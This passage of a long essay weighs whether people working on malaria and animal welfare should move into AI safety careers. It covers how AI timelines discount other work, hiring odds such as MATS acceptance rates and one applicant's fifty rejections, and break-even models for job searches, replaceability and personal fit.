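The remaining argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that people should save their money and wait. The researchers answered that a field that pauses loses its staff and their knowledge, and may have nobody left to respond when the change comes. They noted that in 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that nuclear weapons would lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government before the end of the century. And if AI is that unpredictable, much of today's AI safety work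 may be useless too.

A critic replied that this misses the main case for AI safety, which is that it does more good than other work, even if other work is still useful. The researchers accepted that they had set that larger question aside. The malaria manager's case supports the critic. In the earlier calculation, she saved 36 lives by staying and about 250 by moving. Cutting the 36 by 8% leaves 33, which hardly changes the comparison. Her decision depends much more on whether her research would save about 250.

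Another commenter suggested the milder claim that AI reduces the value of other work by 50 to 90%. The researchers agreed that AI can remove much of the value of some projects, but did not think one percentage fits every project. The examples here support their view, since the loss was 8% for nets and 57% for the pledge. AI can also make a project more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons achieves little while few people know how to make such weapons, but it could prevent a lot of harm once people can learn how from AI.

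The sharpest disagreement about bed nets was over which years of benefit to count. One commenter argued that nets last only about three years, so nobody should hesitate to fund them unless they expect AI to transform the world within about four. The protection does end that soon, but most of the benefit GiveWell counts comes from the decades a saved child goes on to live. Another commenter assumed that GiveWell credits each saved life with 40 more years. If humanity had only five years left, the benefit would be an eighth as large, and a charity would have to save a life for £625 to do as much good as it now does for £5,000. The commenter thought relieving severe depression or the suffering of chickens would then look better than saving lives. Both commenters can be right, because nets are a safe choice if AI transforms the world without ending it, but a much worse one if AI is certain to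 end it.

*Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* quotes a worker at the Against Malaria Foundation who wrote that AGI timelines make no difference to the daily work of making net distributions efficient and transparent. Speaking personally, the worker said they follow vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread chosen genes through a mosquito population, because those could change the job sooner than AGI.

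### Whether AI would end factory farming

Animal advocates disagree about whether powerful AI would end factory farming without a special effort. In *What could AI mean for animals?*, Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farmed animals, describes both sides. Optimists expect AI to make people rich enough to do without factory farms, to invent substitutes that are better than meat, and to persuade people to treat all animals as well as they treat some. Pessimists fear that people will take factory farming to other planets and that AI systems will make today's attitudes permanent. Bollard accepts neither view. He observes that the meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which made it more efficient, but largely shunned technologies that would have helped the animals.

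Much of the dispute is about cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. One blogger estimated an 80% chance that people develop it and a 70% chance that it then displaces factory farms, which makes the chance of both 56%. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts the 80%, assuming transformative AI arrives, but calls the 70% too optimistic. If the second figure were 40%, the chance of both would be 32%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would eat the meat and governments would allow it.

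*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* reports that Bollard made a similar point when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether AI would solve the problem within ten years. He answered that even excellent substitutes would face cultural and political barriers, and that better technology might also make farming more intensive. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* gives an example of such intensification. An AGI that treated animal protein as the best kind might replace cows with fish, which convert feed more efficiently, and spread new methods across millions of farms before advocates could respond.

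People who expect animal farming to end think their opponents underestimate how fast it would happen. AI might design a cheap way to make substitutes for animal products without years of trial and error, and newly rich investors could pay for many factories at once. One person guessed that this would take perhaps a couple of years. Researchers who had defended work on other causes conceded that building the factories was probably not the main obstacle. They still doubted that people would want the substitutes, though they thought a very large price difference might change the culture quickly. *Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* adds that farming needs little mental labour, so smarter AI may not affect it much at first, but rapid industrial growth later could still displace the established companies.

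People in rich countries can already afford meat from well-treated animals, but most buy the cheaper kind. This is evidence against the idea that wealth alone will end factory farming. It is weaker evidence about how people would respond to substitutes that cost far less than meat, because nobody has ever been able to buy them. Even on the blogger's figures, there is a 44% chance that cultivated meat does not replace factory farms, so animal campaigners have little reason to assume that AI will make their work unnecessary.

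### How far animal advocates should change course

Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, offers six alternatives to carrying on as usual. Advocates can:

- concentrate on results they can get quickly
- predict how AI will change farming and prepare for it
- build up skills, money and research
- try to make AI systems, or the people who control them, care about animals
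- work on the welfare of AI systems, which may themselves come to suffer
- work on making AI go well for every being that can suffer

Harris thinks that ignoring the prospect of transformative AI is clearly wrong for anyone who expects it soon, unless they are unusually well placed to help in a world where it comes late. He warns that seeking quick results would require many advocates to change what they do, because many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. His example of work with quick results is the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps farmers adopt more humane slaughter. He is nonetheless least optimistic about this option, since advocates who pursue it are less likely to abolish factory farming before AI arrives. For the long term, he suggests preventing bans on cultivated meat and campaigning for laws against factory farms on other planets.

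Harris drew on a short review that the animal group Anima International had requested from two people who mostly think about AI. They spent about three days on it and concluded that radical changes to the field were "not yet warranted", but that advocates should discount slow projects heavily. One estimate of the group's work in Poland assumed that a typical company commitment would stay relevant for 37 years. The reviewers cut this to 9 as a rough allowance for AI. As a crude rule, they suggested ignoring any benefits more than ten years away.

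They were sceptical of most projects aimed at the world after the change, because they could not tell whether those projects would help. For example, an AI that learned fixed rules about the treatment of hens might keep some form of farming going that would otherwise have disappeared. They thought advocates should instead watch for decisions that would be hard to reverse. The US government, for example, buys surplus farm products, and a law providing for such purchases could keep farms running after people had stopped eating meat.

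A commenter objected to writing off everything after the change, because McDonald's might survive in a very different economy and have no reason to drop its cage-free policy. One of the reviewers replied that even the futures people consider fairly normal will probably be stranger than they imagine, and that advocates should at least not assume a pledge will keep its full value. If the company's pledge has a 30% chance of surviving the change, s in the formula falls towards 0.3 instead of 0, and the expected benefit rises from 4.3 million to 6.0 million hen-years.

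In 2026 another writer, who endorsed several of the reviewers' recommendations, argued that many animal advocates still underrate how strange the future would be. AI systems that thought a hundred times as fast as people could fit 500 years of progress into five. They would replace campaigners, lobbyists and lawmakers as well as the scientists who develop cultivated meat. The writer therefore thought it made no sense to predict that AI will make cultivated meat cheap while today's farm lobby keeps it illegal. In the writer's view, either AI progress stalls and ordinary campaigning continues to matter, or the world changes so much that factory farming does not survive.

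That seems too confident, because AI could transform research some years before it transformed governments and farms. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* also suggested that digital minds might settle the rest of the galaxy and leave Earth to people, who could keep farming for a thousand years. But the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the writer, Harris and the reviewers all agree that campaigns with quick results are reasonable in case AI stalls or proves too unpredictable to influence. They would all be wary of a plan that needs fifteen years of ordinary conditions to work.

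### Changing the work without changing the cause

*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argues that people in every cause should plan for AI, but not that all of them should switch to AI safety. The simplest way to plan for AI is to aim for benefits that arrive sooner. A commenter on the article estimated that paying for equipment to stun shrimps before slaughter would keep half its value even if the world were certain to end in ten years. The malaria manager would have to change little, because nets and seasonal medicine already work within a year or two.

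People can also use AI in their present jobs. Other commenters on the article mentioned two evaluations in African countries that found very large effects from AI tutoring. Evidence for health is more limited so far, and funders are paying to collect it. The grants database Granted AI lists a $60 million programme from the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to evaluate AI tools that help health workers in poorer countries with triage, diagnosis and referral. Skill with today's tools may not stay valuable for long, though, since AI gets easier to use as it improves.

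A third option is to work on how AI systems treat animals. Advocates write training material, design tests that measure a model's concern for animals, and lobby AI companies. Anthropic added animal welfare to the things its model Claude should weigh, and the next models scored noticeably better on a test of harm to animals. One advocate first credited this addition, but concluded after more research that Anthropic's general approach to teaching values was more likely the cause. It is therefore unclear how much campaigning for similar additions would achieve, and nobody knows whether today's training will shape much more powerful systems. Harris also warns that pushing too hard could alienate researchers or provoke a public backlash.

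*Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* (Xia, 2025) compares work on AI and animals with ordinary AI safety. Suppose there is a 5% chance of doom, a 5% chance of a world that is wonderful for everyone, and a 90% chance of one that is all right for people but bad for animals. AI safety work mostly aims to prevent doom. Someone who cares about animals might do more good by working on the 90% case, unless doom would be more than 18 times as bad as that case or is easier to prevent.

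The 90% figure is an illustration, and Xia points out that part of it may consist of worlds in which AI changes little. If half of it does, the threshold falls from 18 to 9. A person who thinks AI that goes well for people will also go well for animals has even less reason to choose the separate work. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as a person's judgment about whether AI would end factory farming. Animal campaigners can also do work that draws on both causes. A former campaigner from The Humane League founded The Midas Project, which pressures AI companies with the methods that animal groups use on supermarkets.

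People in global health can work on how poor countries gain from AI. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $10–30 million for this, mainly to prepare for a world transformed by AI rather than to use AI as a tool. If AI speeds up drug discovery much more than clinical trials, approval and delivery, poor countries may wait years for cures that already exist. AI could also take over call-centre and software jobs that have helped some countries grow, and reduce the tax revenue that pays for their clinics. Coefficient Giving might fund projects such as trial networks, stronger tax systems and aid for workers who lose their jobs.

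The malaria manager's skills could become more valuable in such a future. She knows how to get medicine to villages before the rains, and somebody will have to deliver whatever AI discovers. Others in her field have started to move toward this work. Devex's *Why AI for good still isn’t scaling* reports that the head of Evidence Action, a charity with 850 staff, is leaving to run the AI Access Initiative, which aims to bring AI's benefits to the 3.5 billion people living in poverty in low- and middle-income countries.

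### What health funders are planning

GiveWell has not reorganised its work around AI. *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) lists uses of AI in global health among several new areas that GiveWell's researchers might explore, alongside medical oxygen and tuberculosis. Staff use AI to review research papers, and they track how well it does their work so that they can prepare for sudden improvements. They have since built an AI tool that checks their work for errors. GiveWell is also testing whether to make more grants that raise incomes. Some of these grants would take years to deliver their benefits, so the case for them weakens most if powerful AI arrives soon.

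In its largest plans, GiveWell assumes that malaria will still need money for years. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) sets a target of at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 to 2032. If AI had a 10% chance of transforming the world each year, the chance of getting through 2032 without a transformation would be only 53%. The plan can still make sense, because each year's nets save lives whether or not anyone needs nets the year after. When GiveWell explained its rapid growth in July, it did not mention AI timelines.

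Coefficient Giving's main reason for spending faster is the growth it expects in donations, and AI is a secondary reason. It thinks transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid, so a fixed sum does more good if donors spend it soon. Two of its leaders disagree about when such AI will arrive. The $10–30 million it offered to prepare global health for AI is at most 3% of the $1 billion it committed to GiveWell for the year.

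## The odds of getting an AI safety job and making a difference in it

The earlier estimates of the value of an AI safety career were for someone who already had the job. On those figures, the malaria manager would save about 250 lives by moving and 36 by staying. But if she resigned to look for work and had only a one-in-ten chance of an offer, she would save about 25 lives in expectation, so she would do better to stay. Few employers publish the odds of getting an offer, and most of the evidence comes from interviews, one training programme's records and a few personal accounts.

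### What experienced applicants have found

In a 2026 study, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, and to 7 people who lead organisations in the field or match candidates with jobs. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as government, law, health care and technology. Thirteen people described the move as their most complicated career change.

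One person applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totaling eight hours. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted. Seven eventually felt they could no longer keep trying. Three had won a grant or a paid fellowship to support their career change.

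One employer reported receiving 670 applications for one special-projects job. Another routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet some jobs stayed open for months, because managers would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. They also find applications harder to trust now that AI can write them. One recruiter phoned applicants and found that some couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. At another organisation, people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in a work trial, while somebody with a less obvious background did very well.

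If each of the 670 applicants spent four hours on the form, that adds up to 2,680 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, to fill one job. Many probably let AI do most of the writing. But even if only a tenth spent that long, the total is still 268 hours.

The study can't show how often people succeed. Most of the 18 participants came forward after the interviewers published an earlier article about how hard the field is to enter, and someone who had found a job in a month had little reason to reply. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had already entered the field from those still trying. So although seven participants were close to giving up, we can't conclude that 39% of people fail. Similarly, 670 people applying for one job doesn't mean that each had a 1 in 670 chance, because good candidates have far better odds than careless ones.

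People in AI safety can undervalue experience in global health. Several of them told an applicant with over 20 years in public health that former government staff are too rigid and rule-bound for the work. The applicant replied that public health staff constantly make decisions without enough information or money. But one person who runs training programmes for the field knows two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk.

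### Admission to MATS and what its alumni do

MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, publishes more about its selection than most employers do. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from between 878 and 1,454 for each of the previous four cohorts. MATS made about 120 offers, so roughly 5% of applicants got one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and that MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

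People who get into MATS seem to do well. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If the same held for the summer 2026 cohort, about 90 of the 2,210 applicants, or 4%, would enter the field through MATS. Others will enter by another route or by applying to MATS again, which it encourages. Fellows can also apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS says about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts were accepted.

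A late-2025 survey of MATS alumni had even better results, but it is weaker evidence. In every cohort with published results, at least 83% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation. However, only 123 people replied, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound.

Neither figure measures the effect of MATS itself, because it chooses one applicant in twenty, and many of those people would have found a job anyway. A better test would be to count how many of the applicants who only just missed a place work in the field two years later. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 survey respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three helped people get hired, whether or not they had become better at the work.

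### One search with fifty rejections

An urban planning consultant in his late fifties, with 30 years of leadership experience, recorded his move into AI safety in unusual detail. From late 2023 to the end of 2024 he spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and some contract work, and talked one-to-one with around 140 people. He applied for 24 jobs in 2024 and 27 more in the first four months of 2025. In those four months he did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and earned him $1,510, and had eight interviews with five organisations. After 50 rejections, he became operations director of MATS in June 2025.

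He already had the skills he offered when he began his search, but while searching he came to understand the field and met people in it who could vouch for him. He volunteered for six months as the part-time chief operating officer of a small research group and drew up a budget for another organisation. Three of his references came from work he did during the search.

His one offer from 51 applications is a success rate of 2%, but his record isn't representative of everyone who tries, because someone who gives up after 50 rejections is less likely to write about it. He also had savings, family support, no deadline and the option to keep working part time, and the malaria manager may have none of these.

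### Why shortages persist when hundreds apply

Organisations can be short of staff and still turn away good people, because newcomers need supervision. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many technical organisations had too few senior people to train juniors, so they hired only those who could work almost alone from the start. They had no room for mistakes, and they relied most on references from trusted colleagues. Some larger organisations had people free to supervise but had already filled all the posts they were allowed.

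Personal contacts can also save time in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger, whereas with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier." This puts the malaria manager at a disadvantage, because the people who could vouch for her are in the malaria field.

The shortage seems greatest among generalists, who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants and found organisations. In spring 2026, two groups that train people for the field estimated that about 20 fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 researchers that year, while about 7 would train 300 people for all other roles. In their experience, an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while an advertisement for another role may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the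 main requirements. The groups based their view on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior people. They were also launching a programme for generalists at the time, so they had an interest in finding a shortage.

Their requirements include knowing a good deal about AI safety, and people disagree about how long that takes to learn. In eight earlier interviews by the 2026 study's team, several people thought a competent senior professional could learn enough within weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no experience of AI safety, who soon made it much more effective. Others thought someone who manages researchers needs to know their subject well. One leader of a small research organisation was not short of people, having just filled a post through a personal recommendation.

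The interviewee who had hired the most people thought the best sign in a candidate for operations was experience at a nonprofit, where staff have to satisfy regulators and plan around grants. The malaria manager has ten years of that experience. MATS heard that successful candidates for policy jobs can build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating processes. The animal campaigner has done all three with supermarkets, but employers also wanted direct experience of government, which he may lack.

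The outlook is less certain for the student. Most technical organisations that MATS interviewed wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but many expected AI to take over much of that work. Within two to five years, they expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people who can choose good research questions and recognise when an AI's work is poor. If she trains for three years, she should train for those jobs rather than the ones advertised today.

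### When it pays to leave work and apply

Someone who was thinking about career changes like these published a mathematical model of them in October 2025. A software engineer leaves her job and applies for AI safety jobs until she gets one or her savings run out. The model has five inputs:

- *c*, what a year of searching costs her, including lost pay
- *a*, the number of applications she makes in a year
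- *p*, the chance that any one application brings an offer
- *g*, how much better a year in the new job would be than a year in the old one, in dollars
- *r*, the rate at which she discounts later years

The gain *g* covers both her own income and the good she does. If she values the good she would do in the new job at $108,000 a year, but would earn $60,000 less and donate $18,000 less, then *g* is $30,000. A discount rate of 1/3 suits someone who expects the job to matter for about three years, perhaps because she thinks transformative AI will arrive by then.

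An offer is worth *g*/*r*, or $90,000 in this example. A year of searching brings *ap* offers on average, so it is worth *apg*/*r* and costs *c*. The search breaks even when the two are equal, which happens at

*p* = *cr*/(*ag*).

With *c* at $50,000 and 24 applications a year, the break-even chance is 2.3% per application. If she searches for up to *T* years, the value of the whole attempt is

V = (*apg*/*r* − *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*ap* + *r*)*T*)) / (*ap* + *r*).

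The part after the multiplication sign is the expected length of the search, with later months discounted. It is always positive, so having more savings increases the expected gain or loss from the bet but never changes a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. The table shows the results for a search of up to six months.

| Chance per application | Chance of an offer in six months | Value of trying |
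|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | −$12,300 |
| 2.3% | 24% | $0 |
| 4% | 38% | $13,400 |

At the break-even point, trying is no worse than staying, even though about three attempts in four fail. So a high failure rate alone doesn't prove that the advice to try was bad.

The result is sensitive to *g*, because *g* is a small difference between large numbers. If the good she would do is worth $93,000 a year instead of $108,000, a drop of 14%, *g* falls by half, to $15,000, and she needs a 4.6% chance per application. If it is worth $78,000 or less, no chance is high enough. The earlier estimates showed that nobody can measure the good done by a year of AI safety work even to within a factor of ten.

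The model also assumes that people can return to their old job, or one as good, if the search fails, so it is too optimistic for anyone who can't. A software engineer may be able to, but the malaria manager's employer will fill her post once she resigns. She therefore risks all 36 lives she would have saved by staying, and needs at least a 14% chance of an offer, ignoring the time the search takes. If her employer would not replace her, she risks 180 lives and needs a 72% chance.

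### What a run of rejections reveals

The formula treats applications as independent, each with the same chance of an offer. In practice, someone who is wrong for one job is probably wrong for the next, because the jobs are similar. Suppose that one applicant in five has a 10% chance per application and the other four have a 0.4% chance. The average is still 2.3%, but the chance of getting at least one offer from 12 applications falls from 24% to 18%, because more of the offers go to people who already have one.

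These applicants can also learn from rejections. Someone who starts out thinking she has a 20% chance of being a strong candidate should lower that estimate to about 7% after 12 rejections. Her average chance on the next application is then 1.1%, which is below the 2.3% she needs, so she should stop searching full time. More savings would only let her continue when the odds no longer justify it.

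The urban planner was a stronger candidate by his 51st application because he had kept meeting people, gaining references and learning what employers wanted. By the same reasoning he should have given up long before then, but that reasoning assumes an applicant's odds are fixed. Rejections should discourage somebody who keeps sending the same application more than somebody who has changed what she can offer since the last one. Three rejections after a final interview should also discourage an applicant less than three from an automatic screen.

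The organisers of one fellowship with a 3.5% acceptance rate worried about the opposite mistake, that promising people would assume their own chance was 3.5% and not apply. A published rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about how she compares with other applicants, but the malaria manager does know something, and she can learn more by asking someone who hires for similar jobs whether her CV would put her among the final ten candidates.

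### How much the runner-up would have done

When an employer hires the best of 670 applicants, that person's advantage over the runner-up depends on how unevenly talent is distributed. The 2025 model compares two possible distributions.

If the amount of good that applicants would do in a job follows an exponential distribution, those above any given level exceed it by the same average amount, however high the level is. The runner-up sets the level that the winner has to beat. So whether there are 10 applicants or 10,000, the winner beats the runner-up, on average, by the amount of good that an average applicant would do.

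In the other, talent has a heavy tail, with a few people far above everyone else. In a Fréchet distribution with a shape of 2, each doubling of a high level leaves about a quarter as many people above it. The people above such a level average about twice that level, so the winner is expected to do roughly twice as much good as the runner-up. The table shows what to expect with 670 applicants, counting the average applicant's impact as 1.

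| | Exponential talent | Heavy-tailed talent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of the best applicant | 7.1 | 25.9 |
| Impact of the runner-up | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| Difference made by the best applicant | 1.0 | 12.9 |

If talent is exponentially distributed, only 14% of what the successful applicant does is extra, compared with 50% if the distribution has the heavy tail. The Pennsylvania student's guess of 30% lies between the two. The malaria manager's move would save about 120 lives at 14%, 250 at 30% and 420 at 50%. All three are more than the 36 lives she would save by staying, but if nobody would replace her, staying would save 180, which is more than the lowest estimate for moving.

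Nobody has measured which distribution fits AI safety better, and the answer may differ between jobs. A brilliant researcher might accomplish many times as much as the next best one, while two capable finance directors would probably do about equally well.

The model also assumes that employers can tell who is best, but the interviews suggest that they often can't. If an employer chooses almost at random among 20 candidates who look equally good, the person hired is, on average, no better than the one who would have been hired instead. Her expected difference in that job is therefore close to zero, and most of what she adds comes from freeing the other candidate for another job.

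When few people can do a job, more of the new hire's work is extra, meaning that nobody else would have done it. If only three of the hundreds of applicants could do the job, and their talent is exponentially distributed, the best of the three does 1.8 times as much as their average, and 55% of her work is extra. If only one person could do it, all of her work is extra for as long as the post would otherwise have stayed empty. So if the malaria manager hears from a hiring manager that the job has been open for six months and that nobody else has passed the work test, she has a much stronger reason to accept than she would as the best of 20 good candidates.

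### Why applicants and the field want different things

An applicant who counts all the good she would do in a job, rather than only how much more she would do than the runner-up, will try to switch too often. Suppose an engineer searches for six months and applies for 12 jobs, each with 670 applicants. The average applicant would do $100,000 of good a year in the job, which pays the same as the engineer's old one, and whoever gets it stays for three years. The search costs her $25,000, including $9,000 that she would have donated. She knows nothing about her own talent, so her chance of getting an offer from any of the 12 is about 1.8%.

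If talent is exponentially distributed, her expected gain over the runners-up is only $5,400, while the causes she supports lose $9,000 in donations. Those causes would be better off if she had stayed at work and kept giving. She thinks the search is worthwhile because the person who gets each job will do about $708,000 of good a year, and a 1.8% chance of doing that for three years seems to be worth $38,000. But that figure includes good that a runner-up would have done anyway. If talent is heavy-tailed, her expected gain over the runners-up is about $70,000, which is more than the lost donations.

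In the model, the conflict between applicants' interests and the field's is far larger. In one heavy-tailed version, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people have reason to keep applying until there are 178,000. In an earlier draft, the two numbers were about 30,000 and over 400,000.

These figures should carry little weight, because they compare the cost of a single application with the cost of a whole failed search. The engineer's cost per application, *cr*/*a*, is about $690, and the model compares this with the $18,000 a year that she stops donating. The comparison gives each application the same chance of success that the model elsewhere gives the whole search, so someone who applies 12 times appears to have about 12 times her real chance of a job. Over the whole search, her private cost is larger than the cost to the causes, since she loses $25,000, of which they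 lose $9,000. An applicant who valued a dollar of good as much as a dollar of income, and who counted only her gain over the runner-up, would be more cautious than people in the field would like.

The conflict still exists, but it has simpler causes. Many applicants don't think about who would get the job if they didn't, and some want it partly because they find it exciting. Employers and advisers benefit when more people apply and lose almost nothing when those people fail. An adviser can count everyone who moved into AI safety after a call, but rarely hears about those who spent their savings and went back to their old work.

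The engineer could avoid this gamble by staying in her job and donating the $25,000 she was willing to lose. At GiveWell's figure of about $5,000 per life, that would save about five lives. She could instead give the money to an AI safety organisation to pay someone it has already selected.

### What employers and advisers could publish

Nobody outside AI safety organisations can tell whether the current number of applicants is too high or too low. Outsiders could judge this only if employers published how many people applied, were interviewed and got offers for each type of job and level of experience. An overall success rate of 5% would be of little use to a malaria programme manager if experienced managers succeeded 15% of the time and recent graduates 2%.

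Employers could also tell rejected applicants roughly where they ranked. Many get no explanation, so they can't tell whether they lacked a skill, described their experience badly or narrowly lost to someone else. One organisation has tried sending general comments to everyone rejected at the same stage. That takes far less time than individual feedback, and would at least let people revise their estimate of their chances.

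Advisers could record a forecast for each person they encourage, then check it. If they give 100 people a 30% chance of finding a job within a year, about 30 should find one. If only 10 do, the advisers are too encouraging, and if 60 do, they are probably discouraging people who should apply. They would have to follow up with both the people who found jobs and those who didn't, and ask what they gave up to try.

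Measuring how much applicants differ in talent is harder. Employers could check whether people hired from large pools of applicants later achieved much more than people hired from small ones. If they didn't, a wider search would mostly waste people's time, and employers could stop taking applications after the first few hundred. MATS has begun to analyse its own selection in this way, but data from one fellowship can't show what happens to people who apply to dozens of employers.

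### Applying without resigning, and founding something new

People can avoid most of the risk by keeping their jobs while they apply. Suppose the engineer searches in the evenings, at a cost of $5,000 a year in time and travel, and sends 12 applications a year instead of 24. With the same values of *g* and *r*, the chance she needs per application falls from 2.3% to 0.46%. After 12 rejections, the applicant in the earlier example still had a 1.1% chance on her next attempt, so she should stop searching full time but could reasonably continue in the evenings.

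The difference is larger still for the malaria manager. If she resigns only once she has an offer, a failed search takes up some of her evenings but doesn't reduce the number of lives she saves, provided her work doesn't suffer. She then only has to decide whether the offer is better than her present job, and no longer needs a 14% or 72% chance of getting one. She might get fewer offers this way, since some work trials last several days and fellowships take months, but she could use leave for a trial and ask her employer for unpaid time off for a fellowship.

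Paid fellowships and career-change grants also make it easier to afford to try AI safety work. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and it accepts applications from policy professionals and people with no machine learning experience. The deadline for that cohort was in September. According to MATS, the first stage of the application takes a few hours, and those who advance in the experimental research track may have to take a coding test of three to five hours. An applicant who is refused a grant has lost little and learned that an informed funder did not want to back her, though applicants in the 2026 study found such grants hard to understand from outside.

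Shorter trials could make the search easier for both employers and applicants. Some organisations told MATS they would like four-week trials designed only to find out who works well, which would let them test four or five times as many people as a fellowship does. The trials would produce less research, but a month of paid work in front of an employer would help somebody with no contacts in the field much more than another written application would.

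Others stop applying for jobs and start their own organisations. Five people in the 2026 study had done this and three were considering it. A founder doesn't take a job that someone else would have filled, and may create several new ones. A former animal campaigner set up The Midas Project using skills that few AI safety researchers have. Suppose a founder gives up a year at a cost of $50,000, and a successful organisation would add $200,000 of good a year for three years. She needs about an 8% chance of success to break even.

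But founders also compete for money and staff. If a donor funds a founder's project instead of another, she should subtract what the other project would have achieved from her own impact, just as an employee subtracts what the runner-up would have done. She may also hire people whom existing organisations needed. One person in the study worried that the field would end up with many small, disconnected projects when promising ones needed help to grow, but added that trying many things at once might be sensible when nobody knows what will work. Before giving notice, the malaria manager could test an idea for a new organisation by asking two or three funders whether they would pay for it.

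## Personal fit, motivation and wellbeing

Personal fit includes how well someone would do an AI safety job once hired and whether they could keep doing it for years. People disagree about how much fit should count in choosing a cause, mostly because they disagree about how much more good AI safety does than other work.

### Weighing fit against cause

Suppose a typical AI safety worker does *R* times as much good in a year as a typical worker in someone's present cause, after subtracting what a replacement would have done. If she is *a* times as effective as the typical worker in her present job, and would be *b* times as effective as the typical worker in the new one, she does more good by moving when

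*R* > *a*/*b*.

Say the malaria manager is three times as effective as a typical health manager and would be half as effective as a typical AI safety researcher. She should move only if *R* is above 6. The threshold is lower for a job that uses more of what she already knows.

| | Effectiveness now (*a*) | Effectiveness in AI safety (*b*) | *R* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria manager, moving to research | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
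| Malaria manager, moving to operations | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Animal campaigner, moving to research | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Animal campaigner, moving to AI legislation | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At the campaigner's earlier *R* of 3, the rule again favours the job on legislation but not the one in research.

Some people think *R* is in the hundreds. If it is 300, the malaria manager should move even if she would be only 2% as effective as a typical AI safety worker, so her fit hardly affects which cause she should choose. But her choice of job within AI safety matters a great deal. She would do 150 units of good a year in research and 450 in operations, a difference of a hundred times the good she does now. If she took a research post from someone of typical effectiveness, AI safety would lose 150 units a year unless that person found equally useful work elsewhere. So people who put *R* in the hundreds have the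 strongest reason to care about fit once they have chosen AI safety.

Uncertainty about *R* restores less of the importance of fit than one might expect. If the manager is 98% sure that *R* is 1 but thinks there is a 2% chance that it is 300, her expected *R* is about 7, which still justifies the research job. The possibility of harm makes a bigger difference. If the work has a 51% chance of helping, with an *R* of 300, and a 49% chance of backfiring, with an *R* of −300, the expected *R* is only 6.

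She may also suspect that the estimates of what research achieves are too high. With the Pennsylvania student's inputs, an average AI safety researcher saves 87 lives a year, counting only people alive now, while the manager saves 10 more than her successor would. To save as many lives by switching, she would need to be only 12% as productive as the average researcher. If doubling the research removes 1% of the risk instead of 5%, she would need to be 57% as productive. If, in addition, nobody would replace her in the malaria programme, she would need to be almost three times as productive as the average researcher, so the decision would depend on her fit for research.

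The campaigner has to be more careful, because he is also unsure how much good he does now. In the earlier estimates, his year of work was worth 450 human lives at the higher moral weight for hens and 34 at the lower one, compared with 87 for AI safety. If he thinks each weight equally likely, he should average the good he would do in each job before comparing them. His present work is worth 242 lives on average, almost three times as much as the AI safety job. Averaging the two values of *R* instead (about 0.2 and 2.6) would give 1.4, which would wrongly favour moving.

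### How much people differ in output

Fit can outweigh a large difference between causes only if people differ a lot in how much they achieve. Benjamin Todd starts 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) with two often-quoted figures: the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90%, and the top 1% of startup founders get 80% of the equity value. He thinks people often underrate such differences but also often oversell them.

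Todd reviewed the research with Max Daniel, who now works at Coefficient Giving. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. On average, a company in the top 0.5% is worth about 400 times as much as one outside it. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author.

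These figures describe results, which can differ far more than ability does. Readers buy the books that others are reading, and scientists tend to cite the same paper even if the next best is nearly as good. Some AI safety work may be like this too, for example if a technique matters only when a leading company adopts it.

Someone choosing a career also has to predict how well they will do, and these predictions vary much less than actual results. Suppose one worker in a hundred produces 100 units and the rest produce 1 each. A very good test picks out ten people in every hundred, always including the top producer. Those ten can expect to produce 10.9 units each on average, and everyone else can expect to produce 1. The test therefore predicts only about an elevenfold difference in output, when the actual difference is a hundredfold.

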